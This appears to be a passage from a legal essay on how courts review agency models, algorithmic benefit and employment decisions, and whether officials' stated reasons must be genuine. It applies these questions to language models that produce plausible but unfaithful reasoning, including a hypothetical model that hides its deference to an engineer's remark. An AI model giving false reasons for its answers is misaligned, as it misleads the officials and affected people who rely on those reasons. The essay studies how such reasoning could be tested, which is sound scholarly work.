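When an agency makes a forecast, it has no observations to check it against, but early data may already look inconsistent with it. In 1998 the EPA told 22 states and the District of Columbia to limit emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Each state's limit for 2007 depended partly on how much fuel its power plants would burn that year. The EPA started from fuel use in 1995 or 1996, whichever was higher, and added growth predicted by a model of the power industry. The model's growth figures were for 2001 to 2010, and the agency applied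 them to 1996 to 2007.

In two 2001 decisions, both called *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit pointed out that plants in Michigan and West Virginia had already burned more fuel in 1998 than the EPA predicted for 2007. The forecast could come true only if fuel use there fell over the next nine years, and the agency had not explained why it would. The judges told the EPA to explain why results that looked arbitrary were reasonable, but they did not decide that the forecast was wrong.

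The EPA kept the same growth rates and published a longer explanation in 2002. It made three main points about the method:

- It knew of no other state-by-state growth projections that used consistent assumptions.
- The modelled years and the regulated years overlapped from 2001 to 2007, and for those years the model would give the same growth either way.
- Adding earlier years would have meant many more calculations, so the EPA would have had to simplify other parts of the model and make it less accurate.

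The agency also had new data showing that fuel use had fallen in both states between 1998 and 2001. In Michigan it was now in line with the forecast for 2001 and 8.7% below the forecast for 2007. Older records showed that fuel use had sometimes declined for several years in a row, so a long decline was less unusual than it had seemed.

The D.C. Circuit accepted this in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The challengers argued that the EPA still had no evidence about growth from 1996 to 2000, and that an error in those years would carry through to 2007. The court thought the agency had reasonably explained why a more elaborate model was not worth the cost. The court relied on both the explanation and the new data, so it is unclear whether the explanation would have been enough if fuel use had kept rising.

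The EPA made a procedural mistake by adding documents to the record without inviting comments on them. The court did not overturn the rule on this ground because the states could not show that their comments would probably have changed it.

### Models that courts upheld

Case (1982), in *Problems in Judicial Review Arising From the Use of Computer Models*, wrote that judges are supposed to examine the facts thoroughly but defer to the agency on policy, and that a model makes the facts behind a decision harder to examine. Appeals courts, which hear most challenges under the Clean Air Act, also cannot hold hearings to question experts. Case thought that courts should sometimes defer less when a model is involved and should get more technical help. The Sixth Circuit cited the article in its Lake Erie decision, but the D.C. Circuit has mostly taken the opposite approach.

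The D.C. Circuit's *Midwest Ozone Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023) concerned a shortcut that the EPA took to meet a deadline. The agency had to predict which places would have too much ozone in 2021, so that it could limit pollution blowing in from other states. It had figures based on measurements for 2016 and a full computer simulation for 2023. For 2021 it drew a straight line between them:

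ozone in 2021 = ozone in 2016 + 5/7 × (ozone in 2023 − ozone in 2016)

If a monitor recorded 82 parts per billion in 2016 and the simulation gave 75 for 2023, the formula gives 77 for 2021, which is over the standard of 75. An industry group argued that the EPA should have run a simulation for 2021, as it had for earlier rules, and that the straight line made the ozone estimates too high.

The judges answered that they had never required a particular modelling method. The EPA had also checked its figures against a full estimate of 2021 emissions and a separate estimate of power plant emissions based on past records and known changes to the plants. The results were consistent, and the industry group had not shown that a simulation would have changed which states faced limits. The EPA compared estimates with other estimates because it finished the rule in April 2021 and could not wait for that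 summer's ozone readings.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the challengers did have a comparison with real data. Ethylene oxide is a gas that manufacturers use to make antifreeze and plastics. The EPA had concluded that for people living near certain chemical plants, the highest lifetime cancer risk from the gas was four times what the agency normally accepts. It based its model on a large study of workers exposed to the gas in sterilising plants. It tried several curves and chose two joined straight lines, so that the risk rises steeply at low exposures and more slowly at high ones. Texas's environmental agency preferred a single shallow line, which put the risk about 3,000 times lower.

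Texas also ran what it called a reality check, using the EPA's model to predict how many of the workers in the study would die of lymphoid cancer. The model predicted significantly more deaths than had occurred. The EPA replied that people with jobs tend to be healthier than the general population, so a fair comparison has to allow for their lower rates of disease. Texas had allowed for a difference of 15 to 16%, but the EPA said the data pointed to 22 to 28%. The challengers did not address this answer in their briefs.

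The court upheld the EPA's model. It gave the agency an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data and noted that the challengers could not name an objection that the EPA had left unanswered. The agency had also explained that it rejected the Texas model because a single line could not follow the pattern in the data, and because a graph that Texas had redrawn to defend the model implied that people with no extra exposure had twice their normal risk of cancer. The judges said that the Texas approach might have advantages, but they did not decide which model predicts cancer better.

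In both the MDI and ethylene oxide cases, the challengers had specific evidence against the model. The outcomes differed because the EPA guessed at a reason to ignore the evidence on MDI, but found a flaw in the ethylene oxide comparison and quantified it.

### A monitor that contradicted the model

In the Fifth Circuit's *State of Texas v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the EPA did not investigate a mismatch between modelled and measured pollution. Relying entirely on modelling by the Sierra Club, the agency had decided that parts of two counties around the Martin Lake coal plant in east Texas exceeded the sulphur dioxide limit of 75 parts per billion. A 2015 version of the modelling predicted between 75 and 145 parts per billion at the airport in nearby Longview, where the EPA's own monitor registered 50.

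The EPA said that the monitor was 19 kilometres from the plant and could not show air quality near the plant. The judges agreed that this might be true, but said it did not explain why the model was wrong at the airport. If the model could not predict the concentration there, they had no basis for believing its prediction at the plant. The Sierra Club's 2016 version gave a lower figure for the airport because it used the plant's actual emissions rather than its maximum allowed emissions. But the EPA had never investigated the original discrepancy, so the court could not tell whether the new version had fixed it.

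The court repeated that a model's imperfections are not enough to send a decision back, but the wording of the Clean Air Act gave it a further reason to do so here. The Act lets the EPA label an area "unclassifiable", and the judges held that the agency must do so when the evidence does not allow a reasonably reliable finding either way. An agency without that third option might have had more room to rely on a doubtful model.

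The plant's owner, Luminant, had its own model, which put the counties under the limit. It was a version of the EPA's AERMOD with adjustments the agency had not approved. The EPA gave detailed technical reasons for rejecting the model, and the court upheld that part of the decision. The opinion replaced one the same court had issued in 2024, which suggests the judges found the case difficult.

Between the two opinions, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Previously, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of unclear wording. The Fifth Circuit noted that judges must still defer to agencies on facts.

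The D.C. Circuit took the same view in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). In 2024 the EPA had lowered the limit on fine particles in the air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. After a change of president, the agency asked the court to strike down the rule. The court upheld it, deferring to the EPA's scientific judgment from 2024. That judgment included giving weight to health studies that estimate people's exposure partly with models. The court accepted this with little discussion, so the case is better evidence that courts still defer to agencies on science than of how closely they now examine models.

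### Why model testing has to continue

The court cases treat testing as something an agency has or has not done by the time it decides. The National Research Council disagreed with this view, and its 2007 study avoids the word "validation" because it suggests a single approval after which the model counts as valid. Modellers once used the word more narrowly, for setting a model's parameters with one set of field data and then comparing its predictions with a second, independent set. This test can show that a model is wrong, but passing it does not show that a complex model is right, because the next set of data may contradict it.

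The study uses the neutral word "evaluation" and applies it to four stages of modelling: choosing the problem, forming a basic picture of how the system works, building the model and applying it. The EPA had traditionally evaluated models only in the last two stages. By then, an error in the basic picture is hard to discover and harder to fix. The study cites limited evidence from groundwater modelling that new data overturn the basic picture in 20 to 30% of analyses. The amount of testing should depend on what is at stake, so a model behind a costly national rule needs more testing than a model behind a minor decision.

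The National Research Council also wants a model to get the correct answer for the correct reason. Modellers can adjust a simple model to match a set of observations even if it leaves out an important process, but it may then fail in conditions the observations did not cover. Adding detail can help, but it also adds uncertain numbers and makes the model harder for the public to understand. The Council found that modellers often add more detail than they need, sometimes because interested groups want their own concerns represented.

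The hypothetical language model that followed the chief engineer's remark has the same problem. To catch its error, an agency would have to test it at plants where the engineer was wrong, or change the remark and see whether the model's answer changed.

Continuing evaluation does not fit easily with court review on a fixed record. The EPA could use the later fuel data from Michigan and West Virginia because the court had sent the rule back for a new decision. If the judges had upheld the forecast in 2001, that case would have given the agency no reason to check it again.

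## Court decisions on algorithms applied to individual people

Courts can uphold a general rule based on a model that is wrong about some places, as long as the model is reasonable overall and the agency has explained it. They require more when a government formula decides how much care one disabled person gets or whether one teacher keeps her job. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property here includes benefits a person already receives and a job she holds under contract. She must be able to find out why the state is taking them away and to contest the decision.

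In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court named three things that determine how much procedure the state owes her:

1. how much she stands to lose;
2. the risk that the current procedure will take it from her by mistake, and how far better safeguards would reduce that risk; and
3. the cost of those safeguards to the government.

A formula's error rate therefore directly affects what the state has to provide. The duty also applies to state agencies and school districts, which the federal APA does not cover.

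### Disability budgets in Idaho

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. In Idaho it pays for care that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor visits the person, fills in a six-page form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and enters the answers into software called the budget tool. The tool starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one participant in 2011, the calculation began like this:

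$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 (her age) + $8,881.87 (her living situation) = $30,167.94

Further adjustments led to a participant's final budget, and her care plan had to stay within it. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 16 participants sued on behalf of everyone in the programme after the state cut some budgets in 2011.

In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge Lynn Winmill traced the data behind the tool. The state's health department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nobody in its systems, and others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, and at the time nobody found out why. The tool thus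 rested on about a fifth of the original records. (The judge put the loss at 66%, which fits only if one counts from the roughly 2,200 records left after the first cull.)

The department argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and that quality control was poor. The department's own analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented.

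Department staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15% of participants too small a budget. The department answered that the average participant used less than the budget allowed. The judge rejected this argument because hundreds of people could still have too little. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a forecast of national emissions, but one participant's surplus does not cover another's shortfall.

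The department knew it needed to recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. It had never counted how many participants received too little, or checked whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began. When staff still reviewed budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. That figure probably overstates the tool's error rate, since people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to seek a review, but the department had no better one.

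Winmill held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived participants of their property and so violated due process. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the tool, and he did not choose between them. He ordered the department to work with the participants' lawyers on a plan to improve it and test it regularly, but said he was not requiring perfection.

He also examined what the department told each person. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states had rejected an earlier notice because it did not explain why a budget had fallen. That court said a notice must contain enough detail for the person to "prepare a responsive defense". The department's third draft had a box for changes that the assessor had "observed or verified". If someone told the assessor that a man could now dress himself, she could tick the box without saying who had told her, and he would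 not know whose account to dispute. Winmill rejected the draft because it did not require the assessor to state what she had relied on. Both sides agreed that the department did not have to attach the evidence itself.

Part of the budget depended on a test booklet whose publisher held the copyright. Participants could look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and the department kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. Assessors added up the scores by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The publisher said copying would reduce its sales and let people prepare for the test. Winmill weighed this against the risk of error and held that the ban violated due process. He suggested releasing only the scoring pages, under an order restricting their use.

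In a partial settlement, the department agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget-setting models. According to a later decision by the US District Court for the District of Idaho, *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, the parties then agreed to design a new tool with an outside consultant and suggestions from participants, a process that might take two years.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

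For about 17 years, nurses at the Arkansas Department of Human Services used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home. In 2016 the department switched to an algorithm that used answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed allowance of between 6 and 81 hours a week. Nurses could not change a tier they thought was wrong.

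Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Louella Jones went from 40 to 19, and testified that she had gone without food and had to stay in soiled clothing. They and five others sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Bradley Ledgerwood* (2017), Chief Justice Kemp recounted their claim that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average. By their figures, it had cut hours for 47% of all recipients in the programme and raised them for 43%. They argued that the most severely disabled had lost the most. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reports that most recipients were limited to fewer than 40 hours, unless they met special criteria such as needing a breathing machine.

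The Arkansas courts did not decide whether the algorithm measured need correctly. The state's administrative procedure act requires an agency to give 30 days' notice of a new rule and describe its substance or the issues involved. In its notice, the department announced that it was merging two programmes and raising a pay rate from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter-hour, but it did not mention the algorithm. The proposed rule and the policy manual did refer to the new system, but they were part of a 242-page packet. The department then wrote to tell recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services".

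The Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reassessing the seven people with the algorithm. It held that they would probably win because the department had given inadequate notice. The court ruled on public procedure, not due process, although the seven were contesting their own hours.

In May 2018 the trial judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted the rules. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative council approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). By the time the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the department had issued a new rule and the trial court had lifted its ban.

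### Teacher scores in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a formula owned by the software company SAS. The formula compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. SAS then divided this score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

index = score / standard error

A teacher with an index between −2 and −1 was rated "below" average, and one with an index under −2 was rated "well below". Dividing by a standard error of 1.5 gives an index of −1.99 for a score of −2.98 and −2.01 for a score of −3.02. These two results led to different ratings, though the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Given that policy, the judge found it hard to believe the district's argument that a hearing officer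 could ignore the score.

SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert tried and failed, although he had seen far more of the code than any teacher could. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but said it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter everyone else's results. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the other scores to be sure of her own.

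In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers. The government had dismissed them after urine tests showed traces of cocaine, and the samples were then destroyed. The controllers received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but an appeals court found that they had been denied due process because they could not arrange their own tests of the samples. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is routine while academics dispute the value of teacher scores.

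The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep them secret. But he wrote that if a public agency bases dismissals on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The district had asked to win without a trial. Smith refused on this one claim, but he did not give the teachers a final judgment. He dismissed their separate claim that the formula was too poor a measure of teaching to use at all. To survive that claim, the formula only had to be a rational means to a legitimate goal, a test that allows governments to use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising test results.

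Smith's treatment of quality is in tension with the Idaho decision, in which Winmill held that a tool's unreliability itself violated due process. Smith objected instead to the lack of any way to check the calculation. The facts explain part of the difference, because Idaho's own staff had conceded that their tool failed at least one participant in ten. But both decisions came from trial courts and do not bind other courts, so it is uncertain how far the Constitution requires agencies to validate a formula.

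The district had already dropped its SAS contract in 2016. Nine teachers began the suit in 2014, according to Education Week (2017), and it ended in a settlement. In a statement released by the American Federation of Teachers, the union side said the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### A credit score in Austria

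The EU Court of Justice has described more fully what a person should learn about an automated decision. The case concerned a private company and data protection law, so it is not a precedent about government benefits. A mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good, although the operator had turned her down as a bad risk.

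The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that are made without human involvement and significantly affect them. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same method over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

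In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain to CK the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must show her which data the company used, clearly enough for her to contest the result. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed with a different address. If the actual assessment differed from the score the company had sent her, the company also had to explain the difference.

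The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access to information whenever access would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore check the company's account even if CK never sees the formula. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the dispute itself was for the Austrian court to decide.

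The formula that Houston's teachers lacked would therefore not have been enough for CK, who needed an explanation that someone without mathematical training could follow. The teachers needed the code and data to find mistakes in their scores. An agency that wanted to meet both demands would have to provide the code and data along with a plain explanation.

### Florida's notices and a new suit in Nebraska

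A 2026 ruling on Medicaid in Florida concerned the explanation people received, not a scoring algorithm. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) covers people who lost Medicaid because the state found their income too high, and whose notices left out the income figure or the limit the state had applied. Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled that the state had violated due process, WUSF (2026) reported.

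*Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026) summarises the ruling for an organisation that helped bring the case. A notice must state the decision, the people it applies to and reasons detailed enough for them to judge whether it is correct. For a decision about income, the reasons must include the household size, the income counted, the category of coverage, any change of category and the income limit. One mother learned only after hiring lawyers that the state might have failed to count everyone in her household. She could have noticed this herself if the notice had given the household size.

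Florida argued that people could get missing details from its call centre. But the centre blocked 54% of calls, waits often exceeded an hour, and agents gave wrong answers. Howard held that the state could not make people search for an adequate explanation. She barred it from ending coverage on income grounds until it corrected the notices.

A Nebraska suit concerns the state's new assessment system, which uses an algorithm to cut home care for many people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, according to the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*. In Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), lawyers for Nicholas Bessey asked a state court to review the decision in his case and issue an injunction. There appears to be no ruling yet.

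Courts dismiss some claims before deciding what the state must explain. Nebraska Appleseed's *8th Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Dismissal of Nebraska Medicaid Enrollee’s Lawsuit* describes a federal case about inadequate notices, brought on behalf of more than 22,000 people. The appeals court upheld the dismissal because of sovereign immunity, which protects states from many lawsuits. One judge dissented.

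### What a written explanation could cure

Idaho had not tested its tool, Arkansas had not told the public about its algorithm, and Houston gave teachers no way to check their scores. Arkansas could correct its mistake in writing, by describing the algorithm to the public and taking comments before adopting it. A letter to each recipient would not have been enough. The court's reasoning did not require the state to change the algorithm.

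In Idaho, a better explanation could have fixed the notices. For example, if an assessor writes that she changed a man's score because his sister said he now dresses himself, he can reply that his sister is mistaken. But a clearer notice could not have made up for the missing tests, because the tool that calculated his budget would still have been unreliable.

In Houston, an explanation would be enough only if it let a teacher redo the calculation. The district gave teachers an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students who counted towards their scores, but none of this let them find an error. In Florida, a few facts would be enough, because anyone can compare a family's income with the limit for its size.

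A language model could write clearer notices than Idaho's, but its reasons would be more like the laboratory's report on the air traffic controllers than the urine samples it was based on. To find out whether the reasons in her notice had affected the result, a person would need her case file and a way to rerun the model, much as the drug companies in *Eisai* needed a working copy of NICE's model.

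## Court decisions on whether the stated reason must be the real one

An agency's explanation can satisfy a court without being the real reason for the decision, just as a language model's reasoning can be plausible but unfaithful. American courts have addressed this mainly in cases about human officials. They judge a decision only by the reasons the agency gave at the time, but they seldom let anyone investigate whether those were the real reasons.

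### The agency's own grounds

The leading case concerned share purchases by the managers of a utility company, Federal Water Service Corporation, which needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganise. While the SEC was considering a series of plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, these would have become shares in a new company, with a total book value of about $1.16 million for the managers' shares. The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it decided that the managers' duty of fair dealing to shareholders ruled out such purchases. It approved the plan only after an amendment made the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest.

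The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already established. In the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the majority found that courts had established no such principles. The SEC also defended its order on a different ground. It argued that it had long experience of reorganisations and knew how much control managers have over their timing. The majority accepted that the SEC might have adopted a strict rule on that basis, but found that the SEC had not done so. They would judge the order only on the grounds the SEC had given when it issued the order.

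Justice Felix Frankfurter explained why courts review agencies differently from lower courts. An appeals court can uphold a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong legal reason, because the appeals court can supply the right reason itself. But Congress had entrusted the policy judgment to the SEC, so judges who upheld the SEC's order on a policy ground it had not adopted would be making the policy themselves. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a Yale Law Journal article, points out that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and argues that the stricter rule for agencies rests on more than distrust of their lawyers.

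Justice Hugo Black and two others dissented. Black expected the SEC to change the form of its decision, and thought the Court was only making the agency "use more words". The SEC ruled against the managers again, and the Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

### Reasons added later

A post hoc rationalisation is a new reason given for a decision after it has been made. FMCSA's lawyer offered one when he told the court why the agency had plotted a point at hour 17 on its crash-risk curve. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the same restriction on such reasons to the head of a department.

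The case concerned DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children apply for work permits and protected them from deportation for two years at a time. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the programme. Her only stated reason was that it was unlawful. A trial judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to improve it. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and issued a memorandum giving three reasons: DACA was illegal, its legality was at least doubtful, and there were policy grounds for ending it, such as a preference for deciding each case individually.

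The Supreme Court said that an agency whose explanation has failed can do one of two things:

1. explain more fully the reasoning it had at the time, without adding new reasons; or
2. make a new decision, for any reasons it likes, and follow the procedure for new decisions.

Nielsen had chosen the first option, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reason. Her policy grounds were new, and so was her point about doubtful legality, because an agency may choose to keep a policy that might be illegal but presumably must act if the policy is illegal. The majority refused to consider either reason and held that Duke's decision was arbitrary, partly because she had not considered ending the work permits and other benefits while keeping the protection from deportation.

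Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the ban on late reasons applies only to what lawyers argue, and that it was pointless to make the department issue a new decision. The majority replied that the problem is "the timing, not the speaker". It said that people can respond properly to a decision only if they know the reasons for it, and that new reasons force them and the courts to deal with a justification that keeps changing. It also said that judges can be more confident that reasons given at the time are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit. This last argument is about whether the reasons are genuine, but the rule itself depends only on when the agency gave them.

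An agency would break this rule if it kept only a language model's answer and asked the model to explain that answer after someone sued. A court could consider the explanation only if it elaborated on a reason the agency had already given.

### Questioning officials about how they decided

Frankfurter had also written the leading decision against investigating an official's reasoning. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for the firms that handled livestock sales at the Kansas City Stockyards. The firms challenged the rates for years, and the case reached the Supreme Court four times. A trial court let them question the Secretary at length about how he had reached his conclusions, including how thoroughly he had studied a record of more than a thousand pages and which subordinates he had consulted. The firms emphasized that he had disregarded one official's memorandum.

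In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have had to answer questions about how he reached his decision. It compared him to a judge, who may not be questioned in this way because that would destroy judicial responsibility. Justice Frankfurter wrote that courts and agencies should respect each other's independence, and that cabinet officers are assumed to be people of "conscience and intellectual discipline".

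Thirty years later, in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed an exception. As Boyer (2021) recounts in *Expanding the Administrative Record*, the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a Memphis park without explaining his decision. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. When opponents sued, he supplied written statements, which the Court rejected as post hoc rationalisations. It said that if a decision comes without adequate reasons, questioning the officials may be the only way to review it. If the agency did give its reasons at the time, challengers must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning officials.

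According to Boyer, courts almost always refuse requests for such questioning. They also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials acted properly and that the administrative record is complete. The agency compiles that record and can usually leave out its internal deliberations, which are typically protected by a legal privilege. A challenger therefore needs evidence of bad faith before seeing the internal material, where such evidence is most likely to be found.

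### The census question

In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce announced that the 2020 census would ask people about their citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in voting. The Census Bureau recommended using existing government records instead, and planned to build a model to estimate the citizenship of the roughly 35 million people whom the records did not cover. It predicted that the question would lower the response rate of noncitizen households by 5.1%.

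In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court majority found the Secretary's choice to add a citizenship question to the census reasonable on the evidence, which under the usual tests would have been enough for the government to win. The Census Bureau had not yet built its model for estimating citizenship and might never be able to check the model's accuracy. With the question, the Bureau would have to estimate citizenship for only 13.8 million people. The Secretary could therefore decide that better data were worth the risk of a lower response rate.

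It lost because the majority did not believe the stated reason. Soon after the lawsuit began, the Secretary filed a second memorandum, which revealed that he had been considering the question for some time and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers then demanded the rest of the record, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. The challengers also obtained evidence from outside the record, though not testimony from the Secretary himself. The evidence showed that:

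- The Secretary began working on the question about a week after he took office, and nothing suggested that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind.
- His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, and saw it as his own task to "find the best rationale".
- The director first sought a request from two immigration authorities, neither of which enforces the Act.
- The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after the Secretary had contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to its letter.
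- The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

The majority concluded that the Secretary's only stated reason "seems to have been contrived". It said the duty to explain is meant to make agencies give genuine justifications that courts and the public can examine. It sent the decision back without ruling that the question itself was unlawful.

The majority also limited its ruling by saying that a court may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency had other, unstated ones, and that political motives are a normal part of policymaking. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented with two others on this point, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought pretext could matter, if at all, only when the record shows that the stated reason played no part in the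 decision, and he expected that the record would almost never show this.

Commentators disagree about the case. *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* (Murray 2020) argues that the Court was wrong and that a sufficiently reasonable justification should stand even if it hides the agency's real motive. Boyer thinks courts should be quicker to let challengers question officials when there are early signs of pretext.

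### Whether Chenery requires the true reason

Some legal scholars rely on *Chenery* to demand faithful explanations of automated decisions. Some of the opinion's language supports them, since it says a court must judge an order on the grounds on which the agency acted. But the majority looked for those grounds only in the SEC's written opinion. Black believed that the commissioners had also drawn on their experience of reorganisations. If he was right, the Court refused to consider one of their real reasons because they had not written it down.

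*Chenery* and *Regents* therefore require an agency to rely on the reasons it gave when it made the decision, but not to prove that those reasons caused the decision. The census case comes closer to requiring that the stated reason be the real one, though it applies only when there is exceptional evidence that the agency invented its sole stated reason.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes 2026) draws a similar distinction for decision records in general. A reader can judge from the record whether the reasons are specific enough to use, but needs outside evidence to know whether they are true. Brandes wrote automatic checks for such records and found that a false record could pass all of them. Brandes also notes that a reader cannot tell an accurate explanation written later from a rationalisation. This is a good argument for the timing rule, even though the rule cannot guarantee that an explanation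 given at the time is true.

The timing rule is a rough but useful filter for human officials' reasons, because officials who must give reasons before anyone sues have less opportunity to tailor them to the lawsuit. It would filter out much less of a language model's unfaithful reasoning, because a model can write a false reason as quickly as a true one, and before it gives its answer. In the invented case of the polluting plant, the false explanation about the readings would already be on file when the agency acted, so it would satisfy the rule. If an official adopted it, it would probably also count as the agency's own reason.

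### Treating a language model as an official or as a model

The law thus mostly protects officials' reasoning from investigation, but it requires agencies to disclose and defend how their models work. A language model calculates its answers like a plume model, but it also writes reasons like an official, so courts could treat its written reasoning either way.

A language model's reasoning could be treated like an official's because judges review whether the stated reasons fit the evidence and answer the objections, which they can do whoever drafted the reasons. Suppose a language model drafts a finding that a plant broke its limit, and an official checks the readings and signs it. The readings support the finding even if the model was really deferring to the chief engineer. Officials have long relied on drafts and advice from subordinates, and *Morgan* prevents challengers from questioning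 officials about how they used that help. Courts almost never demand proof that a person's stated reasons are the real ones, so it may seem odd to demand it of a language model. Thomas also warned that inquiries into pretext could lead to endless disputes over evidence in court review, and disputes about a system with billions of parameters could take even longer.

This argument is convincing when the official has checked the evidence independently, but much weaker when the official has read only the model's explanation or when the model's answer goes straight into a decision.

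The case for treating a language model like any other agency model is that the reasons for shielding officials do not apply to software. The Court protected the Secretary of Agriculture out of respect for the independence of the executive branch. Thomas traced the presumption of regularity to the same respect, and to officials' oath and duty to carry out the laws. A language model takes no oath, and testing it does not require officials to give evidence about their thinking.

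The duty to give reasons also works partly through its effect on human officials, who tend to take more care over a decision they must justify and worry about reputation and review. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of the duty: improving decisions, helping people contest them, respecting the people on both sides as thinking agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. The paper argues that explanations from an AI system cannot restrain a human decision-maker whom the system has replaced. It concludes that such explanations serve only the last purpose well, which is risky because they can make people accept a decision without making it any better. This argument applies less to an official who still makes the decision and has to defend it.

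A language model is also much easier to test than an official. In the census case, it took thousands of internal documents to persuade the majority that the stated reason was contrived. An agency that has kept the prompt and the exact version of the model can rerun the prompt several times with different pollution readings. If the answers stay the same even when the readings fall well below the limit, the readings probably did not affect the original answer. This test provides direct evidence of whether the stated reason was the real one, which courts can rarely settle about a person.

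For these reasons, the rules for agency models seem to fit a language model's written reasoning better, while an official's own reasons should keep their usual protection. In practice, the two would be hard to separate. If an official signs an explanation that a language model wrote, a challenger will want to know whether the official checked the evidence or just accepted the text. The stockyard firms asked the Secretary of Agriculture similar questions, which *Morgan* normally bars. The agency might also leave its prompts and the model's drafts out of the record by claiming they are internal deliberations. An official's signature could then protect the model's reasoning from the testing courts expect for other models.

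## Experiments that test whether a model mentions what influenced its answer

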